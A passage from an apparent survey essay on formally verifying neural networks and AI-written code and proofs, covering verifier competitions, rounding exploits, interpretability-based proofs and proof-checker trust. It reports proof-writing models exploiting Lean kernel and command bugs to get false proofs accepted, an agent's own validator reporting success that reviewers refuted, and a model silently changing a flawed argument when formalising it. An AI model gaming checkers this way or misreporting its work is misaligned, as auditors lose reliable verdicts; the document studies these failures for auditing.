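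Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, which includes claiming a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT (the runner-up in 2025) had 94, and a newcomer called Agate had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. Other false proofs may have gone uncounted, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions and the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while no other tool managed more than 123. It may have used a better method, but a false proof there would probably have gone unnoticed because the proposers had filtered out most of the questions with counterexamples.

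Auditors would not have to trust the whole verifier if it wrote out its proofs for a small, separate program to check, as proof assistants do. Ladner and colleagues name such proof checking as a long-term goal for the competition.

This matters more now that language models write verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, with no incorrect answers on record. Vibecheck runs as fixed code, but a learned model wrote that code. If the model gets something wrong, such as how transformers normalise their inputs, the same error could appear in both the verifier and a system that the model helped to build. Separately checked proofs would remove this link too.

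### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Memory is one reason the networks stay small. Besides the weights, CROWN has to store matrices that connect each layer's bounds to the input, and the standard tools need all of this to fit on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques that developers use to train large models across many processors, and tested both with two GPUs.

The first, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU half of every matrix and half of the multiplication. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, it cut the peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, though, the tested version falls back on intervals for some of the intermediate bounds. With six layers, the final bounds were still sound, but they differed from those of a single GPU by as much as 792, which made them far too loose to prove much.

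The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage. Each GPU keeps half of the weights and assembles each full matrix just before using it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks.

These savings disappeared once the verifier began to split cases. Each subproblem needs its own slopes for the relaxation, and in one six-layer network the slopes used about 1.5 gigabytes while the weights used 1.5 megabytes. Dividing the weights between two GPUs saved no memory in that network, and the extra communication slightly raised the total. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that future work should divide the slopes instead.

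The network with 262,144 hidden units has about a billion weights, as many as a small language model. But all of its nonlinearity is in a single layer, and the experiment computed only bounds, without any case splits. The only transformer tested had 75,000 parameters. Ten rounds of branch and bound on it used about a gigabyte of memory on each GPU, more than 3,000 times the size of its weights, and no verdict was reported. OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as that transformer.

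### Which questions have an input set

However fast a verifier is, someone has to give it an X and a ψ. Both are easy to write for ACAS Xu, because the five inputs are physical quantities that describe the two aircraft, and the outputs are scores for a few possible turns. An engineer can require that the network never advise flying straight on when the other aircraft is in a certain region. Other problems in the competition involve checking whether a controller keeps a drone stable, or whether the predicted life of an aircraft part stays in the expected range. In all of these problems, someone can bound the inputs with inequalities.

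To verify that a language model never helps with fraud, the auditor would have to say which input texts belong to X. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5,000 prompts of a thousand tokens, far too many to list. Even if the auditor could list them, the words of a prompt do not determine whether it belongs in X. A request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice is ordinary office work if the invoice exists and fraud if it does not, and the prompt can be identical in both cases. Putting every possible text in X does not help, because ψ would then have to separate the helpful replies from the criminal ones. The network outputs a score for each possible next token, and no linear inequality on those scores means "this assists a fraud".

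The auditor could train a classifier to draw the line, but then the specification would contain a learned component. The specifications for the competition's two sentence classifiers, its networks most relevant to auditing a chatbot, already depend on learned models in a similar way. One network recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical queries. To build the specifications, researchers took a sentence from the dataset and generated variants by altering characters and words, and by having a language model, Vicuna, rephrase it. A second learned model, Sentence-BERT, turned each variant into a list of numbers. The researchers then drew the smallest box around those points in a 30-dimensional space and used a verifier to try to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label.

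α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these questions within 20 seconds each, proving 418 and refuting 662. It is harder to say what the verdicts mean. A user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply. Conversely, a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence at all, in which case the violation is harmless. Everything that connects the proof to language depends on Vicuna and Sentence-BERT, which no one has verified. The verifier is independent of the network it checks, but the question is not independent of learned models.

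The proofs about transformers cover small photographs in which every colour value may change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Each photograph has 3,072 such values, so there are up to 3^3,072 altered versions, or about 10^1,465. For 123 photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that none of these versions would change the label. The proofs don't cover other photographs, even of the same scene from a slightly different angle. The two transformers label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly, and robustness doesn't improve that accuracy. A comparable proof for a language model would show that tiny changes in the numbers that represent a prompt leave the next token unchanged, but most auditors want to know something quite different.

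The range of possible questions is growing, however. The competition's original format did not let a property refer to the same network twice, but the version its organisers introduced in 2026 does. One of the fairness tests for a loan agent needs this, because it requires that two applicants with the same income and debts get the same answer, whatever else differs between them. If a small network scores the applications, an auditor can now write that test as a single question about a pair of inputs. The format still cannot express whether the agent steers older customers towards expensive loans.

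### Proofs over real numbers, machines that round

The mathematics so far treats f as a function on real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after every step. The order of the steps can therefore change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the representable numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart and the sum rounds back to 100,000,000. In the same arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Over the real numbers, both expressions equal 1.

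A dishonest developer could build such a sum into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves as proved on a machine that gets 1 and differently on a machine that gets 0. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks that detect and exploit the order and precision of the operations in their environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Careful verifiers already allow for their own rounding by widening their intervals, which makes them theoretically sound, meaning that the bounds contain the exact real-number output. Szász and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee practical soundness, where the bounds contain whatever the deployed machine computes, and argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation. In the example above, a verifier that adds in the second order gets a bound of exactly 1, which is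 correct over the real numbers but wrong on a machine that gets 0. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented efficient ways to find inputs that break the guarantees of two verifiers.

How much rounding errors should worry an auditor depends on whether the developer is honest. In an honestly built network, they are usually tiny. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a shallow network's multiplications between two GPUs, the bounds moved by about 0.00000003, so an auditor who requires a margin of even 0.001 could ignore the difference. But audits exist partly because developers may be dishonest, and a margin on the output doesn't protect against a network designed to magnify a tiny difference into a large one.

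The auditor can also limit the proof to one machine by specifying the hardware, software version and order of operations. The competition's organisers did something similar in 2026 by running every claimed counterexample on a fixed release of one software package, though they admit that borderline cases could still come out differently on other systems. A cloud provider that moves a model between different kinds of processor would need a proof for each kind. Researchers are also working on guarantees that account for rounding from the start, as the title of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) indicates.

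### Making networks easier to verify

Defenders of these methods can reply that developers should train networks with verification in mind, rather than try to verify whatever network they happen to produce. In certified training, the training program computes bounds like those above and penalises the network whenever the worst case within them would be a mistake. The network gradually acquires weights for which simple bounds are tight. The textbook on verification describes results that give this approach some theoretical support. They show that a network can have a close substitute for which interval bounds suffice, although constructing the substitute directly is likely to take exponential effort.

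One set of questions in the 2026 competition came from six networks trained in this way. Before selecting the questions, the proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It settled 95% of the 60,000 cases, which is a fairer indication of what a cooperative developer could achieve than results on the hand-picked questions. The 2,994 cases that timed out took about 35 days of machine time.

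Certified training reduces accuracy. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. One network with certified training labelled 83.5% correctly and was provably robust on 66.0% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8/255, those figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the share of images with a proof fell to 60.3% and the share on which the verifier timed out rose from 6.6% to 14.3%. A developer under commercial pressure would presumably choose the more accurate network, which would leave the auditor with more unresolved cases.

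Others hope that faster algorithms will help. Ren and colleagues noticed that the bound nearly always improves with each split along a branch of the tree, so a verifier can jump several splits ahead and then search backwards for the point where the proof first succeeds. This reduced the average time by 17–30%. The α,β-CROWN team reported in 2025 that a new way of discarding cases had more than halved the running time on some control problems. The gains over a longer period are larger. When Katz and colleagues first verified the ACAS Xu networks, single questions took anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 of them within the limit of 116 seconds per question. But if every open unit doubles the number of cases, a verifier that handles each case twice as fast can deal with only one more open unit in the same time. Tighter bounds help more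 than raw speed because they make some splits unnecessary.

Once someone has written X and ψ, verifying a retrained network takes machine time and almost no labour, whereas a program proof can require a person-year of new work when the system changes. A company that retrains a small network every week could therefore verify it again each time.

This favours the most modest reply, which is to verify small components whose failure would be serious. A bank's loan agent might consist of a large language model that talks to customers and a network of a few thousand parameters that scores the risk of each payment. An auditor could prove that, for every permitted amount and account balance, the score never falls when the amount rises. The researchers behind the sentence classifiers suggest using them similarly, as verified filters that screen what a larger system receives. In either design, the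 proof covers only the small network, so the language model can still report the wrong amount and a harmful request can still pass the filter. To prove anything about the large model itself, researchers would have to simplify it first or base the proof on a simpler account of how it works.

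## Proofs that use a simpler account of the network

A verifier that splits cases works through a network unit by unit, even when hundreds of units together do something simple. An auditor who knew what those units compute together could reason about that instead. Suppose that, on every input in X, each output score of a simple function g is within δ of the corresponding score of the network f. If g scores the right answer more than 2δ above every other answer, then f must also rank it first. The auditor then has to prove that the scores stay within δ of each other and that g gives the right answer a large enough lead. Both proofs may be easier than a direct proof about f.

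### Proof length and tightness

Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps that a person can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such findings into proofs about how often a network is right. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

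All the networks worked in much the same way. The attention mechanism, which decides how much each input contributes to the output, gave each number about 3.4 times the weight of a number smaller by one. The largest number therefore got the most weight, and the network copied it to the output.

The longest proof ignores this account and simply runs the network on every input. A shorter one uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. A still shorter proof lumps together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst about them. These shortcuts can only underestimate the accuracy:

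| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three distinct numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat the smaller numbers as one worst case | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The second cuts the work by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Among the shortest proofs, small choices can greatly change the guarantee. One proof guaranteed 63%, but a cruder estimate of the terms that the simpler account left unexplained lowered this to 0.0003% for about the same amount of work. A bound that low is called vacuous because an auditor learns nothing from it.

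These unexplained terms are the main obstacle to extending such proofs to larger networks. They look like noise, and nobody knows how the noise in different parts of the network combines, so a proof has to allow for the most harmful combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

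### What a wrong account costs

People or learned tools have to find the simpler account, so a critic could object that the audit again depends on fallible judgement or learned components. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) give the best reply in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They studied small networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their verifier takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed accuracy. They require that this figure never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the explanation.

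The verifier builds an idealised network from the explanation, then calculates the most by which the real network could differ from it. An input counts towards the guarantee only if the idealised network's lead for the right answer is larger than that maximum difference.

Suppose someone claims that the networks of Gross and colleagues output the first number they read, when they output the largest. The idealised network would be wrong on most inputs and far from the real one on many others, so the guaranteed accuracy would fall towards zero. A wrong account therefore makes the guarantee looser but not unsound. This holds only if the verifier uses the actual weights to measure the gap between the two networks. If it relied on the explanation for that gap, a wrong explanation could lead it to overstate the accuracy.

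The same property lets researchers compare explanations. Two earlier papers had explained these networks in conflicting ways, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. Using their own explanation, they proved that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, and the proof ran three times as fast as trying all 14,400 inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source.

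A weak bound is harder to interpret because the network may be inaccurate, it may work differently from the account, or the proof's estimates may be too loose. An auditor who relies on a learned tool to find the account can't get a false guarantee as a result, but may not get a useful one.

### From toy networks to language models

The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP layers, the blocks of units between attention layers in most language models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a compact description of one such block in networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock. Each unit computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and together the units approximate an integral. But people had to discover this description, and it applies to only one kind of task.

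*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main bottleneck. It proposes to generate the proofs from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model using a small number of active features. One procedure could then turn any crosscoder into a proof. If ε is the error bound at one layer, the bound at the next is

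K·ε + e

where K is the most by which that layer can magnify a difference and e is the new error that the crosscoder's description introduces there. With K = 3 at every layer, an error could grow almost 20,000-fold over nine layers. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the bounds were vacuous for the whole model but not within a single MLP layer. Part of e comes from treating features as if they acted separately. Training the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each unit raised that feature's average share of the unit's input from 30% to 60% at almost no cost in accuracy, which suggests that better-designed descriptions could tighten the bounds.

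Ordinary network verifiers can also measure the gap between a network and a simpler account of it. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) looked for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task. They used α,β-CROWN to prove that a candidate circuit's output stayed close to the network's for every small change to an image. Finding circuits by testing sampled images took less than a second, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of those circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful under all such changes. All the circuits found with verification did, and they were only slightly larger. The verified search took 3 to 50 minutes on small image classifiers, and it only works on networks small enough for the verifier to handle.

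*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) is the work closest to an audit of a language model. Interpretability researchers often train a replacement network for each layer, whose features have readable labels, and take those labels to describe what the model is computing. In one example, the strongest features for a request were about growing a pathogen. After a slight rewording, the strongest features were about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

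Ladner and Althoff certify an upper limit on the difference between a layer and its replacement, mostly in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Both the limit and the differences that deliberate attacks find rise in later layers, so the verifier's looseness does not fully explain the increase. Training one replacement with verification in mind cut the certified limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived rewording. Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its predicted next token in 21% of cases when a single word is swapped for a synonym.

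These certificates cover individual layers. For each layer, Ladner and Althoff base the input set on sampled activity, and they have not proved that it contains every output the earlier layers could produce. Chaining the layers into a proof about the whole model would require larger sets, about five times larger at one layer of GPT-2.

The argument that a wrong account only makes the bound looser also does not cover the feature labels. A language model usually writes these by summarising the inputs that activate each feature. If it labels a feature "workplace culture" when the feature responds to pathogens, the certified gap does not change, because the proof concerns only numbers. The replacement may also have no feature for a dangerous idea, in which case the idea never appears in the report. An auditor who wants to know what a model is thinking about still has to trust the learned labeller.

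Questions about accuracy don't need such labels, but they need a definition of the right answer for every input. A requirement like fairness has no such definition. An accuracy bound of 95% also doesn't identify which inputs make up the other 5%.

### Translation into weighted automata

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing a transformer with a weighted automaton, a much older kind of model. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads or writes symbols. A weighted automaton also attaches a number to each starting state, move and stopping point. Multiplying the numbers along each path that produces a sequence, then adding the products, gives the sequence's weight.

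Suppose an agent's log contains only A for an approval and P for a payment, and an automaton with two states describes how the agent behaves:

- In state 1, no approval is waiting. The agent writes A with probability 0.6 and moves to state 2, writes P with probability 0.1 and stays, or stops with probability 0.3.
- In state 2, an approval is waiting. The agent writes P with probability 0.5 and returns to state 1, or stops with probability 0.5.

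Starting from state 1, the log "AP" has weight 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09. An auditor may want to know the chance that the agent ever makes an unapproved payment, which is a P written in state 1. If u is this chance starting from state 1 and v is the chance starting from state 2, then u = 0.1 + 0.6v and v = 0.5u, so u = 1/7. This result accounts for all of the infinitely many possible logs. Standard algorithms can also decide whether two such automata give every sequence the same weight.

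The translation starts from the fact that attention computes a weighted average. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a memory, can compute the same average by keeping running totals. (The published formula divides by the total weight twice, but removing one division corrects it.) The weights depend on the final token, so the recurrent network must be given that token in advance or keep separate totals for each possible final token.

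Agarwal and colleagues then fill in a large table. Each row is a possible beginning of a sequence, each column is a possible ending, and each entry is the network's output for the two joined together. If every row is a combination of the same r rows, an automaton with r states can reproduce the outputs. Otherwise, they keep the r most important patterns in the table and bound the error from discarding the rest.

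The translation approximately preserves the output of one attention layer on sequences up to a chosen length. It leaves out the MLP layers and the stacking of layers in a real language model. The computation required also grows exponentially with length. With ten symbols and a maximum length of three, there are 1,111 possible beginnings and as many endings, so the table has 1.2 million entries, which a laptop can handle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of just two, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such obstacles kept them from trying the method on real transformers.

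They also describe a test for auditors who can't see the weights, which samples a model's output and checks whether its distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The result is statistical, and the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to the number of possible sequences. A close match may also be too weak to rule out rare faults. If the automaton never produces a forbidden log, but the probabilities that it and the model give to each sequence differ by 0.02 in total, the model could still produce a forbidden log 1% of the time, or up to 10,000 violations for a bank with a million logs.

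### Networks written to a specification

Developers can avoid searching for a simple account of a network by building the network from one. In *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives a rule in plain language and writes a short program that sets every weight of a small network, without training data. The 15 tasks include validating card numbers, finding the day of the week and detecting check in chess. The networks have 127 to 194,618 weights.

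Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of the networks as exactly right on every input in a stated domain. One of these, the day-of-week network, first needed a correction to a constant that had put every answer off by one day. A tax network is guaranteed to be within $1.90 of the correct amount. The other two tasks, one of which is decoding a noisy signal, have no exact answer to prove.

The card-number network shows why these proofs are fast. There are 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit inputs, but the network's output depends only on a running total computed from the digits, which has 145 possible values. A program that tracks those values from digit to digit covers every input in 0.1 seconds. The slowest proof, for chess, took 63 seconds. Training is unlikely to produce networks that are this easy to verify. When the researchers trained the same design on ten million card numbers, it did no better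 than guessing.

The certificates also deal with rounding, which dishonest developers could exploit when a proof assumes real-number arithmetic. Most of the written networks use small whole numbers or short binary fractions as weights. If the absolute values of the terms in every sum add up to at most 2²⁴ times the smallest step between values, 32-bit arithmetic makes no rounding errors, whatever order the terms are added in. This guarantee no longer holds if a machine switches to 16-bit arithmetic to save time.

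Proofs revealed limits that tests had missed. A network for finding shortest paths passed every test on maps of up to 200 points, but its certificate shows that the network is correct only up to a distance of 4,096. On a longer path, it failed at the predicted step.

To test the method on new rules, the researchers gave 30 specifications to separate sessions of Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers certified 25 of the first attempts as exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents at every whole dollar tested. An open model with 27 billion parameters passed 23 of the 30 under a rule that allowed tax errors of up to a dollar, and 25 when it had more time to reason and could run its code.

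The language model's role does little harm to independence in checking the weights, because exhaustive enumeration, a solver or another fixed method decides whether they are right. The reference answers are a weaker point. For the fresh specifications, they came from "the author session that ran the study", apparently also a language model, so a misreading shared by both sessions could go undetected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an outdated tax schedule would also go undetected.

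The method works only for rules with exact answers, and nobody has used it to certify a transformer. It suits hardware that runs only neural networks, or systems that mix learned and exact parts. For a rule used on its own, Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler, and an auditor can check that program directly.

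## Checking code and mathematical proofs written by models

When a language model writes an ordinary program, the auditor can demand a proof along with the code. The model searches for the proof, and a fixed program only has to check it. Donaldson quotes the statement that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" from a 2026 funding call by ARIA, a British research agency.

### From a loop to a verdict

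Suppose a bank asks a model for a function that goes through a list of payment requests and keeps the total it releases within a limit:

```
total = 0
for each request a:
    if a <= limit - total:
        release a
        total = total + a
```

All amounts are 32-bit whole numbers, which run from 0 to 4,294,967,295. The specification requires that the released amounts add up to no more than the limit. The list can have any length, so a verifier cannot follow every possible run. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and still true after each pass. Here the invariant is that `total` equals the sum of the amounts released so far and does not exceed `limit`. The verifier derives three proof obligations from it:

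- Start: nothing has gone out yet and `total` is 0, so the invariant holds.
- Each pass: if `total` ≤ `limit` and `a` ≤ `limit` − `total`, then `total` + `a` ≤ `limit`. If the function refuses the request, nothing changes.
- End: if the invariant holds after the last pass, the released amounts add up to no more than `limit`.

An SMT solver looks for numbers that break any of these. There are none, so the function meets its specification for every list.

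Specialists used to have to invent the invariant. A language model can now guess it, and a bad guess does no harm because it fails one of the obligations. For example, "`total` never exceeds half the limit" fails the second obligation, and "`total` is never negative" is true but too weak to meet the third.

A programmer might have written the test as `total + a <= limit`, which means the same in ordinary arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a sum that exceeds the largest number starts again from zero. If the bank has already paid out 9,000 and the next request is for 4,294,967,000, the computed sum is 8,704, so the test passes and the bank pays out more than four billion. A verifier that models 32-bit arithmetic rejects this version, because `total` no longer equals the sum released, and it can give the auditor a counterexample like this one.

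### Why the prover does not have to be honest

Dafny works this way for programs in its own language, and Verus does so for programs in Rust. Lean and Rocq require a complete proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++ and treats everything that produces proofs as untrusted, including Lean's own proof-writing component.

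With C(φ, π) as the checker's answer on statement φ and candidate proof π, soundness means:

for every φ and every π, if C(φ, π) = 1, then φ follows from the axioms

"Every π" includes proofs written by a model that someone has corrupted. The model can output any π, but in a valid proof each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a permitted rule. If the axioms are true and the rules derive only true statements from true statements, no line can be the first false one, so a valid proof cannot prove a false statement.

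This argument assumes that the model controls only the proof π. The auditor therefore has to fix the statement and the permitted axioms in advance, and run the kernel where the model cannot tamper with it.

### What the verdict still depends on

A verdict on a running program has a larger trusted base than the kernel:

- the kernel or, for Dafny and Verus, the whole verifier and its solver
- the axioms and the logic itself
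- the specification, including every definition it uses
- the formal description of the programming language or processor
- the compiler and hardware that run the program after the check

In 2026, people and AI models found several holes in the first of these. On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Patrick Hulin found the bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026). The malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

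Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited another bug in the kernel. A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report. According to Lean's notes, this bug did defeat comparator. Nanoda, a checker from outside the project, did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. In September, Lean's developers announced fixes for three soundness issues found through adversarial testing with AI. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to produce two separate proofs of "False".

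A model can exploit such a hole without anyone intending it to, because training on proofs rewards whatever the checker accepts. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one proof-writing command report success without the usual kernel check. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, relied on this bug. Another command, `native_decide`, adds Lean's entire compiler to the code that must be trusted, and known compiler bugs have yielded proofs of "False". The paper recommends that evaluators specify which commands are allowed and list the axioms each proof uses.

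*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* gives three ways to address doubts about a proof checker's kernel: check the proof again with an independent verifier, prove the kernel correct in a further theory, or keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect. The second requires trust in the further theory, but *Keel* (2026) shows that it is practical for a small checker. Keel runs inside Linux and checks proofs that small add-on programs are safe to load. Its developers proved in Lean that it is sound and that its running time and memory use have linear bounds, which matters when a machine has to wait for the result. Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

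The solvers behind tools like Verus can be checked in a similar way. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified checkers for solvers' answers, and these certified all 3,282 Verus queries in a test. But even verified checkers still needed outsiders to try to break them. The formal rules for one stage of the translation failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' own validator had reported full success in every round. In the fourth round, a reviewer found that two parts of the system read a specially crafted symbol differently, which allowed a false query to pass as certified.

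A compiler bug can also turn a correctly verified program into faulty machine code, and neither the verifier nor a person reading the source code will detect the fault. Donaldson cites studies that found bugs in Dafny's compiler by random testing, but is not fully convinced that bugs in verification tools pose much danger in practice. That may be right for developers who want their code to work. An auditor dealing with a dishonest developer, or with a model trained to get past the checker, has more reason to worry.

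### From 20 person-years to 102 days

The verification of seL4, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. A later study of seL4 and other large developments, which Donaldson cites, suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement.

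Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe a comparable project in which Claude Code, an AI coding agent, wrote most of the proof under their direction. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel with 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. Even if both had worked every day, they would have spent little more than half a person-year. Their theorem is about the compiled bytes, so the proof does not rely on the compiler being correct. They used an existing formal description of the processor, and the work uncovered one bug in that description and 11 in xv6.

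The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, which is 240 lines of proof for each line of code in xv6, compared with 19 for seL4. Nobody has to read the proof because Rocq checks it. The whole development has since been moved to Lean, which would have been daunting for people alone.

The two projects are not directly comparable. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what an abstract specification describes, and had to build much of its own machinery. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that processes always make progress, or that one process cannot leak information to another. They also needed considerable expertise, since they designed the overall approach themselves and wrote prompts about three times the length of their paper. But these differences are too small to account for the whole saving in labour.

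This supports Donaldson's view that models crossed a threshold in late 2025. He expects models to help most with writing proofs. He is less sure about fully automatic verification, because a clever model cannot make a system's state space smaller. He also sees growing evidence that models can repair proofs after the code changes. If so, an auditor would no longer face a person-year of work for each new feature. He warns that the computing is expensive and that only people with access to the best models can benefit.

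His own project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs language models for customers. That software has an unusually clean specification, because a transformer computes its next token as a defined mathematical function. A proof would show that a provider's optimised software computes that function, but not that the model's answers are acceptable.

Success rates are much lower for weaker models working on their own. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models C programs containing an assertion, a condition that must hold at a certain point. The models had to add loop invariants and other annotations that let a verifier called Frama-C prove the assertion. On 360 programs from a 2025 competition, the best model succeeded on 15.7% at the first attempt and on 47.5% within 32 attempts. In an agent workflow, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25.8% of these programs with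 five separate attempts and 57.5% when it could use the verifier's feedback to revise its work over five rounds.

The study did not test the frontier models that impressed Donaldson, so its results don't contradict him. They also show why easy checking is valuable even when a model usually fails, since an auditor can automatically reject 31 bad attempts and keep the one that works.

### The mathematics that OpenAI released

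Mathematics provides a larger test of the same arrangement. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all the solutions for an earlier set of ten results cost roughly $2,000. The model also produced a Lean certificate for each of the ten.

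The next release came out before verification was complete. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the results without one might contain errors. A day later it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

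Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a sign error, but a model translating a written argument into Lean may correct the error first, so an accepted Lean proof does not always show that the written argument is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with GPT-6 Astra in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They claimed, correctly, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, but gave a proof that wrongly factorised it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorisation fails at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for a Lean version of this proof, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result.

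Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. The group does not claim that the paper is wrong and accepts that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

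The mismatch matters less for code than for mathematics. Mathematicians want to learn from the argument, whereas an auditor of the payment function mainly needs to know that the limit holds, so any valid proof is enough. The auditor still needs to read the formal statement, because a model's plain-language summary of what it has proved may be as unreliable as its plain-language proof.

### Faster checks that prove less

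Most software never gets a proof, and auditors can use several cheaper fixed checks. Each would treat the faulty version of the payment function differently:

| Check | What it does | Where it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Type system | Rejects operations on the wrong kind of data before the program runs | The faulty test, which adds one whole number to another as the types allow |
| Static analyser | Searches the code for known kinds of fault without running it | Rules that nobody has given it, such as the payment limit |
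| Sanitiser | Stops a running program when it makes a memory or arithmetic error | Code that no test reaches, and often wrapped sums, which C permits for unsigned numbers |
| Fuzzer | Runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs | Inputs it never tries, and wrong results that cause no crash |

These checks can work on a scale that proofs have rarely reached. Ghanem cites an automated analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine language models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same kinds of errors, so a second model checking the code might have missed many of them.

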